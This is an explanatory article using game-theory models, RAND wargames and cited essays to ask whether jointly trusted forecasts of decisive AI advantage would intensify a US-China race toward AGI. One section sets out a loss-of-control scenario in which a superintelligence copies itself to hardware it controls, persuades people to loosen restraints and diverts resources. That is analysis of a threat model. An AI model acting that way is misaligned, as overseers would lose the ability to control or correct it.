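# Would trusted forecasts of a decisive AI advantage speed up an arms race?

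## What do forecasts of a decisive AI advantage claim, and why would it matter if rivals trusted them?

A forecast of decisive AI advantage is a prediction that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming military and economic power over every other state. Most such forecasts concern the United States and China. Other forecasts are that people would lose control of AI this advanced, which would be a disaster for all states, whichever one built it. Some researchers hope that rival governments would agree to hold back if they trusted the same forecasts. Others expect the reverse, because a government convinced that AI brings dominance has a stronger reason to build it first.

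Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, sometimes abbreviated to ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no settled test for either. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) don't share a definition of AGI, though the editors note that most definitions include human-level performance on valuable tasks, generality and some degree of autonomy.

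A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Nuclear deterrence makes the last condition the hardest to meet, because even a state that is losing a war can destroy the winner's cities. A lead that leaves a rival's nuclear missiles usable is therefore not decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance lets a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still holds, for instance through a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A strategic monopoly also upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will.

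### The dominance forecast

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the dominance forecast from its advocates' public statements. The paper ends with a call for urgent international coordination, so it is not a neutral survey. The forecast is a chain of predictions that starts with AI systems taking over most of the work of AI research. Progress would then no longer depend on the number or skill of human researchers, and each improvement would speed up the next, so a small lead would grow until nobody could close it. The leader would use the same systems for military research and develop, for example, cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation, or missile defences good enough to make that retaliation harmless. It could then force every other AI programme to stop, by threat or by attack, and so make its position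 permanent. The whole forecast assumes that the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it, though advocates do not always say so.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the boldest version in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main analogy is the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat Iraq in a 100-hour ground war, although Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's decades did. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive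 if AI progress is fast enough.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy doesn't show whether an AI advantage could defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner makes a separate argument for that case. He argues that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces before a war began, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. "It would simply be no contest," he writes. These are conjectures about technologies that do not exist, and whether they are sound is a separate question from what would happen if governments believed them.

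Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more guarded claim. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures its AI supply chain, builds quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition then uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offers a share of the benefits to countries that support it, until its opponents do better by taking the bargain than by competing. Amodei allows that the lead might be only temporary, but says the coalition "may be able to" make it durable, a result he optimistically describes as an "eternal 1991". He calls the plan his current guess at the best way forward. Amodei predicts much less than Aschenbrenner does, but his plan aims for the same kind of advantage. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic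 restated the plan's political half, that democracies must lead in AI and so shape the rules that govern it. The physicist Max Tegmark replies in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy harms American security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They agree that the advantage from superintelligence could be decisive, but recommend against pursuing it. They write that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were ...". Because rivals can see this too, the three expect them to sabotage any project that comes close.

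### The loss-of-control forecast and its neighbours

The second forecast accepts most of the same steps but rejects the assumption about control. Amadori and colleagues describe developers building superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it reliably pursue its operators' goals. The system plans better than the people trying to restrain it. It might copy itself to hardware it controls or persuade people to give it more freedom. Or governments and firms might hand it one decision after another because rivals who delegate move faster. Almost any goal it pursued would require energy and computing power, and at some point it would divert resources that human life depends on, after which nobody could reverse the outcome.

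Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95% and that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is 0%. Amodei gave 10 to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, an estimate that covers deliberate misuse and AI-induced conflict as well as failures of the AI itself.

Amadori and colleagues name three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to do a great deal of human work faster and more cheaply while sovereign states, economies and the military balance stay recognisable. Many of them, including LeCun, also expect slower progress. A government that agrees may still compete hard in AI, as states do in any important industry, but it has no reason to fear subjugation or extinction and little reason to want a treaty.

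Some people's views fit more than one of these groups. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as a statement of the dominance doctrine. They also cite it as an example of replacement, because most of it describes cures and economic growth in a world that still has ordinary politics. Amodei's estimate of the risk of catastrophe fits the extinction doctrine. Aschenbrenner also expects serious trouble with control, and wants a long American lead partly so that the United States has time to pause for six months at a dangerous moment. One person can believe both that superintelligence would probably make whoever controls it dominant and that it might well escape control.

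### Racing and restraint as games

Fear can drive an arms race even when neither side wants conquest. In what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, the steps one state takes to defend itself look like aggression to another, which arms in turn and so confirms the first state's fears. Hendrycks and colleagues describe competition over AI in these terms, as the product of a need for safety in a world with no central authority. Amodei offers his entente as protection against conquest by autocracies, but a Chinese official could read "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" as a plan for China's permanent subordination. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, faults a later essay by Amodei for leaving out the security dilemma altogether.

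Whether two states that fear each other can avoid a race depends on what each stands to gain and lose, which game theory can set out in a table. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once between holding back and racing. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B. At first, only how each state ranks the outcomes matters. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state can gain by changing only its own choice.

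In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays better whatever the rival does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 10 if both held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. Talking and goodwill do not help, because even a state that fully trusted its rival to hold back would get the most by racing.

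A trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, differs in one respect. The numbers below come from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, whose own table makes sense only if one reads the column player's payoff first:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that races while its rival holds back now gets a payoff of 2 instead of 12. Each state does best to match the other's choice, so there are two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but doubt about what the other will do keeps them from it.

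If *q* is A's confidence that B will hold back, then holding back is worth 10*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q*. Holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, A would need to be more than 50% confident. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence each side needs that the other will hold back.

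They hold that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. Their argument accepts the racers' premises that the technology would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. On those premises, they argue, a race would give a rival reason to attack before the project is finished, produce a system strong enough to defeat any army and perhaps beyond control, and give a handful of people at home power over everyone else. These dangers reduce the value of winning alone from 12 in the first table to 2 in the second. Someone who thinks the winner would control its AI and keep its political system intact would return that value to 12.

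### Belief, shared belief and known belief

The payoffs in such a table are the ones that leaders expect, which may differ from the ones they would actually get. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its real powers. It matters, then, who believes a forecast and who knows that they do. A forecast may convince one government only. It may convince both, each in private. Or both may believe it and each may know that the other does, which makes it a jointly trusted forecast. (Game theorists keep the term "common knowledge" for the unlimited version, in which each also knows that the other knows, and so on without end.)

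An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why leaders who privately fear superintelligence might still build it. Suppose American leaders think that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not, which they consider equally disastrous because it would end in either lost control or Chinese supremacy. Abstaining therefore seems twice as likely to end in disaster, so they build despite their sincere fear of losing control.

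Now suppose that Chinese leaders privately hold the same fear. Nothing changes in Washington, because the 20% is an American estimate of Chinese conduct and the Americans cannot see that fear. The estimate falls only if they learn that Beijing also believes the forecast and is therefore much less inclined to build. Once it drops below 10%, abstaining becomes the safer choice. Chinese leaders are making the same calculation about the United States, so each side has to learn what the other believes. Amodei mentions a domestic parallel, that repressive governments survive by denying citizens "a certain kind of common knowledge". Each citizen may see that the emperor has no clothes and still stay at home, not knowing how many others have seen it.

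Whether both sides trust the forecasts matters less to a government that sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If it expects to control its AI and dominate with it, racing is its best choice whatever the rival thinks. Learning that the rival shares this belief gives it a reason to see every new data centre the rival builds as a bid for supremacy.

Those who hope shared forecasts will help base their case mainly on the trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals need a mutual understanding of the dangers of a race, and suggest that once political leaders share it, fear of the resulting conflict "may be enforcement enough". Their own payoff table does not quite guarantee this, since mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when both sides know all the payoffs, and each must still expect the other not to race. The AI policy scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues,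 asks whether mutual assured destruction would have worked if the leaders of the nuclear powers had held vastly different ideas of what the weapons could do. Sarah Kreps has a more modest hope, that faster and more open development would give states consistent expectations and fewer occasions to misjudge one another, with or without a halt.

Aschenbrenner objects that if Washington and Beijing take AI seriously enough to worry about safety, they will also realise that "economic and military predominance is at stake". In his account, the arms agreements of the 1980s held because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating could not bring victory. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a state can win by secretly breaking an agreement, so each side will expect the other to try. He therefore calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful and thinks the United States should offer China a deal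 only once it is clear that America will win. Katzke and Futerman also assume a decisive advantage and well-informed governments, but they predict that those governments would rather stop racing.

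## Why would a trusted forecast of dominance make rivals race harder?

Katzke and Futerman write that a state unaware of the military advantage superintelligence might bring would lack a motive to race for it. Once it knew, how hard it raced would depend on what else it had to weigh, and a few simple models make it possible to work this out by hand.

### A contest of effort

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth *V* to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each chooses its effort, measured in the same units as the prize, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one state puts in 30 and its rival puts in 10, the first has a 75% chance of winning. Economists call this a Tullock contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly describes the race for AGI or superintelligence as one that at most one party could win.

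A state that spends *e* while its rival spends *r* can expect

*V* × *e*/(*e* + *r*) − *e*

One more unit of effort raises the expected prize by *V* × *r*/(*e* + *r*)² and costs 1, so the state keeps adding effort until that gain falls to 1. Its rival faces the same choice, and both settle at the same effort, *r* = *e*. The gain from one more unit is then *V*/(4*e*), which equals 1 when *e* = *V*/4, so each state spends a quarter of the prize.

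With a prize of 100, each rival spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so its expected net gain is 25. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. Against a rival that spends 25, spending 35 gives an expected net gain of 23.3, and spending 15 gives 22.5. If both had spent only 5, the odds would still have been even, and each would have had an expected net gain of 45.

Now suppose both governments come to trust a forecast that the prize is worth 200. Each then spends 50, twice as much as before, and their odds of winning stay the same.

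If the loser also gets something, the prize in this arithmetic is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. If both states come to expect 100 more whoever wins, neither changes its effort. A forecast that AI will cure diseases and enrich every country, whichever one builds it, would therefore not speed up this race. A forecast of dominance widens the difference, because the winner gains power over everybody and the loser loses the security it has now.

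Suppose instead that only one government believes the forecast and values winning at 200, while the other still values it at 100, and each knows the other's view. The same method gives an effort of about 44 for the believer and 22 for the sceptic. The sceptic's effort falls slightly from 25 because it is less effective against a rival that is trying harder. Their combined effort is about 67, compared with 50 when neither believes the forecast and 100 when both do.

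### Racing against a shared risk

Nothing in this contest makes racing dangerous. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, add a danger that falls on both sides. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*, the value of using an AGI that somebody else built. (These letters stood for the two states in the earlier tables; here they are payoffs.)

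If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability *x*, which is less than 50%. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers misuse of the technology, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers.

Suppose Country 2 stays at the baseline. Country 1 can do the same and expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*, or it can accelerate and expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other, accelerating is worth

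(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

more than holding to the baseline. The term 0.5 − *x* is the extra chance of winning that acceleration buys, and *A* − *B* is the winner's advantage. Country 1 accelerates if their product exceeds *c*.

If Country 2 accelerates instead, both countries lose *c* whatever Country 1 does. Accelerating too raises Country 1's chance of winning from *x* to one half without adding to its loss, so it is always the better choice.

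The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, because accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. When that value is smaller than *c*, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Restraint here means a slower and safer pace toward AGI, which still arrives.

Take *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10. Acceleration buys 20 percentage points of extra chance, so the winner's advantage has to exceed 50 before racing pays against a cautious rival. Suppose at first that the winner gets 60 and the loser 20, an advantage of 40:

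| Winner's advantage of 40 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 40, 40 | 22, 38 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 38, 22 | 30, 30 |

A country that breaks ranks gets 38 instead of 40, so neither has a reason to. Then both governments accept a forecast that the winner will get 100, which doubles the advantage to 80:

| Winner's advantage of 80 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
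|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Accelerating while the other country holds back now brings 66 instead of 60. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although only the forecast has changed and the danger from racing is the same as before.

The case for restraint also weakens well before that threshold. In the table with an advantage of 40, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 22, rather than the 30 it would get by racing too. If *q* again stands for its confidence that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice only when *q* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, or 80% here. The figure would be 40% with a winner's advantage of 20 and 100% with an advantage of 50, at which point no amount of trust is enough. Up to that point, each increase in the forecast advantage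 means the two governments need to trust each other more.

Forecasts can also change *x*, the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating. Suppose the governments learn that cutting safety work speeds up a project much more than they had thought, so that the cautious country wins only 10% of the time. *x* then rises from 20 points to 40, and even the smaller advantage of 40 gives a country that accelerates alone an expected gain of 16, which exceeds the loss *c* of 10. A trusted forecast of catastrophe would raise *c* and so discourage racing.

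Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs, and conclude that these shared beliefs determine which game they are in. But restraint requires both governments to think the advantage is modest, so one believer is enough to start a race. Suppose Country 1 puts the winner's advantage at 80, Country 2 puts it at 40, and each knows the other's estimate. Country 1 accelerates whatever Country 2 does. Country 2 doesn't believe the forecast, but it knows Country 1 will accelerate, and its payoff is 30 if it matches Country 1's pace and 22 if it stays cautious. So it accelerates too.

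In the effort contest, the sceptic eased off slightly when its rival came to believe the forecast, but in the RAND model the sceptic joins the race. This is because the contest makes each side pay for every unit of effort, whereas in the RAND model a country whose rival is accelerating has already suffered the only possible loss from racing, so it loses nothing more by joining in. Real governments have to pay for data centres and power stations, so a poor or sceptical one might let a determined rival pull ahead.

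### When AGI might arrive soon

Countries can change their pace of development over time, so in a second version of the model Abraham and colleagues let them play in rounds, each of which can be thought of as a year. In each round there is a fixed chance *h* that AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs above. (The RAND report writes this as 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive.) Otherwise, each country collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and plays again.

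Suppose each country picks a pace and keeps to it. Its total expected payoff is then the AGI payoff, plus the interim return multiplied by (1 − *h*)/*h*, the number of rounds it can expect to play before the one in which AGI arrives. If AGI is likely soon, there will be few interim returns and the final prize counts for more. Mutual restraint holds when

*h*/(1 − *h*) × (net gain from racing when AGI arrives) < interim gain from restraint

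The net gain from racing is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*, as before. The interim gain from restraint is how much more a country earns per round when both countries hold to the baseline than when it accelerates alone. This gain might be positive because steady investment in useful products pays better than an emergency programme.

With the winner's advantage at 80, the net gain from racing is 16 − 10 = 6. If the interim gain from restraint is 4 and there is a 20% chance of AGI each year, the weight *h*/(1 − *h*) is 0.25 and the pull towards racing is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. This is less than 4, so mutual restraint holds, even though the one-round version of the same game was a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint fails once the yearly chance of AGI passes 40%. At 50%, for example, the weight is 1 and the pull is 6.

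In this example, the two governments now expect AGI after two years on average instead of five, but their views on how much winning is worth and how dangerous racing is have not changed. A trusted forecast of early arrival can end restraint by itself if governments already think the winner's advantage is large.

The proviso matters because the same formula can give the opposite result. With a winner's advantage of 40, as before, racing brings a net loss of 2 when AGI arrives. If racing also earns 4 more per round until then, perhaps because faster firms win more customers, restraint holds only if *h* is above two-thirds. A forecast of early arrival supports restraint here because it shortens the period in which racing is profitable. An earlier date gives the final outcome more weight, and that outcome may favour either racing or restraint.

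Abraham and colleagues also examine an agreement backed by a "grim trigger" threat: both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. A country that cheats gains an edge for one round but is worse off in later rounds. If the advantage is still 80 and accelerating earns 4 less per round than restraint, whether one country does it or both, the threat preserves restraint at a 50% annual chance of AGI, where restraint failed without it. At 80% the threat fails too, because AGI will probably arrive in the same year as the cheating, leaving no later year for the punishment.

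Such threats also require each country to notice when the other accelerates. Abraham and colleagues therefore say cooperation will be workable only if the United States and China have robust ways to share information and verify each other's commitments.

A forecast that named an exact date would give two governments that trusted it a further reason to race, wherever racing also gave each an advantage in the meantime. Game theorists have long known that when two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, both defect from the start. Defection in the last round can't be punished, so both defect then, which removes the penalty for defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. An exact date would act as a known last round. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by making the arrival date random.

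### What the model leaves out

The RAND model assumes two identical countries and a guaranteed winner, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. They note that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models, and China on spreading them through its economy. If so, China would expect a fairly good outcome from coming second, so its *B* would be high and a dominance forecast would influence it less. The model also starts the two countries level, although knowing who leads can change how much risk each will accept.

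The two-rival contest also leaves out private firms and other states. Adding rivals raises total effort. By the same derivation, four equal contestants would each put in effort worth three-sixteenths of the prize, for a total of three-quarters, compared with half for two contestants. A treaty between two governments would leave the forecast dominance just as attractive to everyone who had not signed.

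In the model, accelerating changes who wins and how dangerous the result is, but *h* stays the same, so AGI arrives no sooner when both countries race than when neither does. The model can therefore explain why rivals would cut corners. Whether a forecast would make AGI arrive sooner depends on how much extra money and effort can speed up development, and shortages of chips or electricity could cancel much of their effect.

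The cost *c* is also the same whether one country accelerates or both, which is why matching a racing rival is always better than holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the risk. If it adds an extra cost *d* to each side, a country facing a racing rival should match it only when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *d*. With a winner's advantage of 40, that product is 8, so a country that thought its own acceleration would add a cost of more than 8 to each side would hold back even while its rival raced. Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a later RAND model to risks that accumulate and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

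The winner's advantage matters most here, but nobody has measured it. If latecomers can easily copy the leader, it could be close to zero or even negative, leaving little reason to hurry. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing a temporary lead in AGI from one that reinforces itself. David Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace an all-out race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". They propose making the United States more resilient, so that AI is less likely to set off a conflict. In the model, a country that could ride out a rival's success would have a higher *B*, which would shrink the winner's advantage and weaken the case for racing without requiring anyone's consent.

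### What players do in simulated races

Unlike these models, which describe states that calculate, simulation games have people make the choices, though for low stakes and in an invented world. One of the best known is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams act out an AI race between states and developers. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a typical game takes four to five hours and has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had failed. He and his colleagues also built an online version, but find the results of the board game more instructive.

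TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports on a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team had decided to block all chip exports to China. The ban was another way of racing, because in the effort contest a state improves its odds by cutting its rival's effort as well as by raising its own. The moderator then told the players that the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are.

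This is weak evidence about forecasts. A journalist's account of one session can't show how often teams behave this way, and the game gives its players competing roles. The players chose to impose the ban themselves, but the moderator decided how much the odds of an invasion jumped, so that jump reflects what the organisers find plausible.

RAND has since run a larger series of exercises called Infinite Potential. According to Rich Girven's description for RAND, the series comprises 52 two-hour discussions of crises involving AGI, across nine scenarios. It totals more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a run. One scenario, Two Moonshots, comes close to the question of dominance forecasts, and Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of it in *Infinite Potential*.

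The players act as senior American officials, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor, and must advise the president on what to do. They start with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company claims to have already achieved AGI and asks for government support.

Players who thought AGI would give its first developer a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views of the winner's advantage also affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players often favoured more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some of their ideas for removing bottlenecks involved giving companies access to sensitive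 or even classified data.

Other players gave more weight to the dangers of the technology and leaned towards an entente with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantage, for the sake of long-term human security. In the RAND model this would be a mistake, because the rival in the scenario is already racing, and matching such a rival is always the better choice. The players' choice makes sense if they thought an American sprint would add to the danger, which is the case the extra cost *d* describes.

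The pattern fits the mechanism, but the exercise was not designed to test it. Everyone received the same intelligence, and the players brought their own opinions about how much the winner would gain. Those opinions may have caused their advice, or people who already favoured a hard line on China may have found a large winner's advantage easier to believe. A cleaner test would randomly assign groups to receive a forecast of either dominance or modest gains. Predd and colleagues do not report how many players took each position.

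The players also debated whether the 12-month timetable was credible and whether the American company had really built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether being first would bring a durable advantage. A judgement that it would have done so would have strengthened the case of the players who wanted to move aggressively, while a judgement that the lead would soon fade would have removed their main argument.

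All of these players were advising an American president, so the six runs don't show how officials in Beijing would react to a report of an American moonshot.

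## Does knowing who is ahead make a race more dangerous?

Rival governments would learn from a joint forecasting effort both how much the winner stands to gain, which the RAND model treats as the winner's advantage, and how close each side is to winning. Forecasters can't predict when a country will reach AGI without estimating its chips, its researchers and the abilities of its best systems, so a government that trusts their estimates for both countries learns who is ahead and by how much. Governments might handle that knowledge well or badly, however much the winner stands to gain.

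### Capability, safety and enmity

The standard model of the problem, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *R*, then picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

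A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Enmity, *E*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works, an outcome it values at 1 − *E*. At *E* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *E* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore has the same role as the winner's advantage in the RAND model.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. Call the gap between them *G*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *G*. The laggard would then win, and its average payoff would be *s* − *G*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *E*). Overtaking pays when

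*s* − *G* > *s*(1 − *E*), which is the same as *s* > *G*/*E*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while staying ahead, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = *G*/*E*, or total safety if the gap *G* is at least as large as the enmity *E*.

With an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the gap is 0.2, so the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. The leader can't risk a safety level of 0.5, because the laggard could then win with a level just under 0.3 and get about 0.3, rather than 0.1 from losing. Both teams would do better if both chose total safety, since the leader would still win and get 1 instead of 0.25, and the laggard would get 0.2 instead of 0.05. With a gap of 0.02, the leader's safety level would be 0.025 and disaster would be almost certain.

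### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two in which the teams know less. In one, nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. In the other, each team knows only its own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Range of capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
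| 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Total ignorance is safest because a team's safety level affects its payoff only if it wins. A team that thinks it has an even chance of winning therefore loses a lot by cutting corners. A team that knows it is weak doesn't expect to win, so it has little to lose by taking risks, and stronger teams must give up some safety to avoid being beaten by it.

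When each team knows only its own capability, the danger is worst when the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. When both teams know each other's capabilities too, the danger comes from their being close together, which happens more often. On a range from 0 to 2, the chance that both teams fall below 0.5 is 1 in 16, while the chance that they are within 0.5 of each other is 7 in 16. Armstrong and colleagues therefore call information about capabilities a hazard. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a later game-theoretic study, uses the same term for knowing too much about a rival's progress.

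The last row of the table is an exception. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level at any given gap, so open knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues found open knowledge safer only where enmity was low and capability mattered little compared with corner-cutting.

They also argued in 2013 that the real state of AI research was close to total ignorance, since organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. A good forecast would end that ignorance by telling each government how far its own resources were likely to take it, even if the forecast mentioned no rival.

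### When the better team can still lose

In this model the better score wins every time, however small the difference. Real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, keep the rest of the model but add a measure of decisiveness, *m*, which sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

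1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the model turns back into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

The result for two states that know they are exactly level can be worked out by hand. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth *E* × *s* to it. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the cost balance when *m* × *E* × *s*/4 = 1/2, so each state chooses *s* = 2/(*mE*), or total safety if that is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9:

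| Decisiveness | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Safety level of two level states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 100% |
| 5 | 62% | 44% |
| 10 | 73% | 22% |
| 50 | 99% | 4% |

Armstrong and colleagues would predict that two evenly matched rivals take no precautions if there is any enmity between them. If luck also affects who wins, cutting corners improves a rival's chances less, and rivals who know they are evenly matched take more care.

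When capabilities are public, some rivals also learn that they are far apart, and they then compete less. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. At 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below 6, a weak state that knows only its own capability still takes risks because it fears being far behind, while states that know each other's capabilities have less reason to.

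Openness doesn't always do much harm when decisiveness is high. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the same example gives a 49% chance of disaster whether knowledge is public or private. The chance would be 20% if nobody knew anything, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that total ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing country may also run dangerous tests, as the United States did with its failed satellite launch in December 1957. The more the loser's conduct affects the total risk, the less each country gains from its own precautions, and the more dangerous the race becomes in all three states of knowledge.

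Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War cases to illustrate how knowing a rival's position can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force could not check this, and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and the Soviet Union 4. If Moscow had revealed its real numbers, the United States might have built fewer. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, however, sped up the race. It proved to Washington that a close rival was ahead, and a neglected American satellite programme became urgent.

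These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. Khrushchev's boast may have alarmed Americans mainly because they feared Soviet intentions. Whether distant rivals relax also depends on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, presents a related model in which the side that is behind in a moderately hostile rivalry does not use a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report from the same line of work that a wider gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous.

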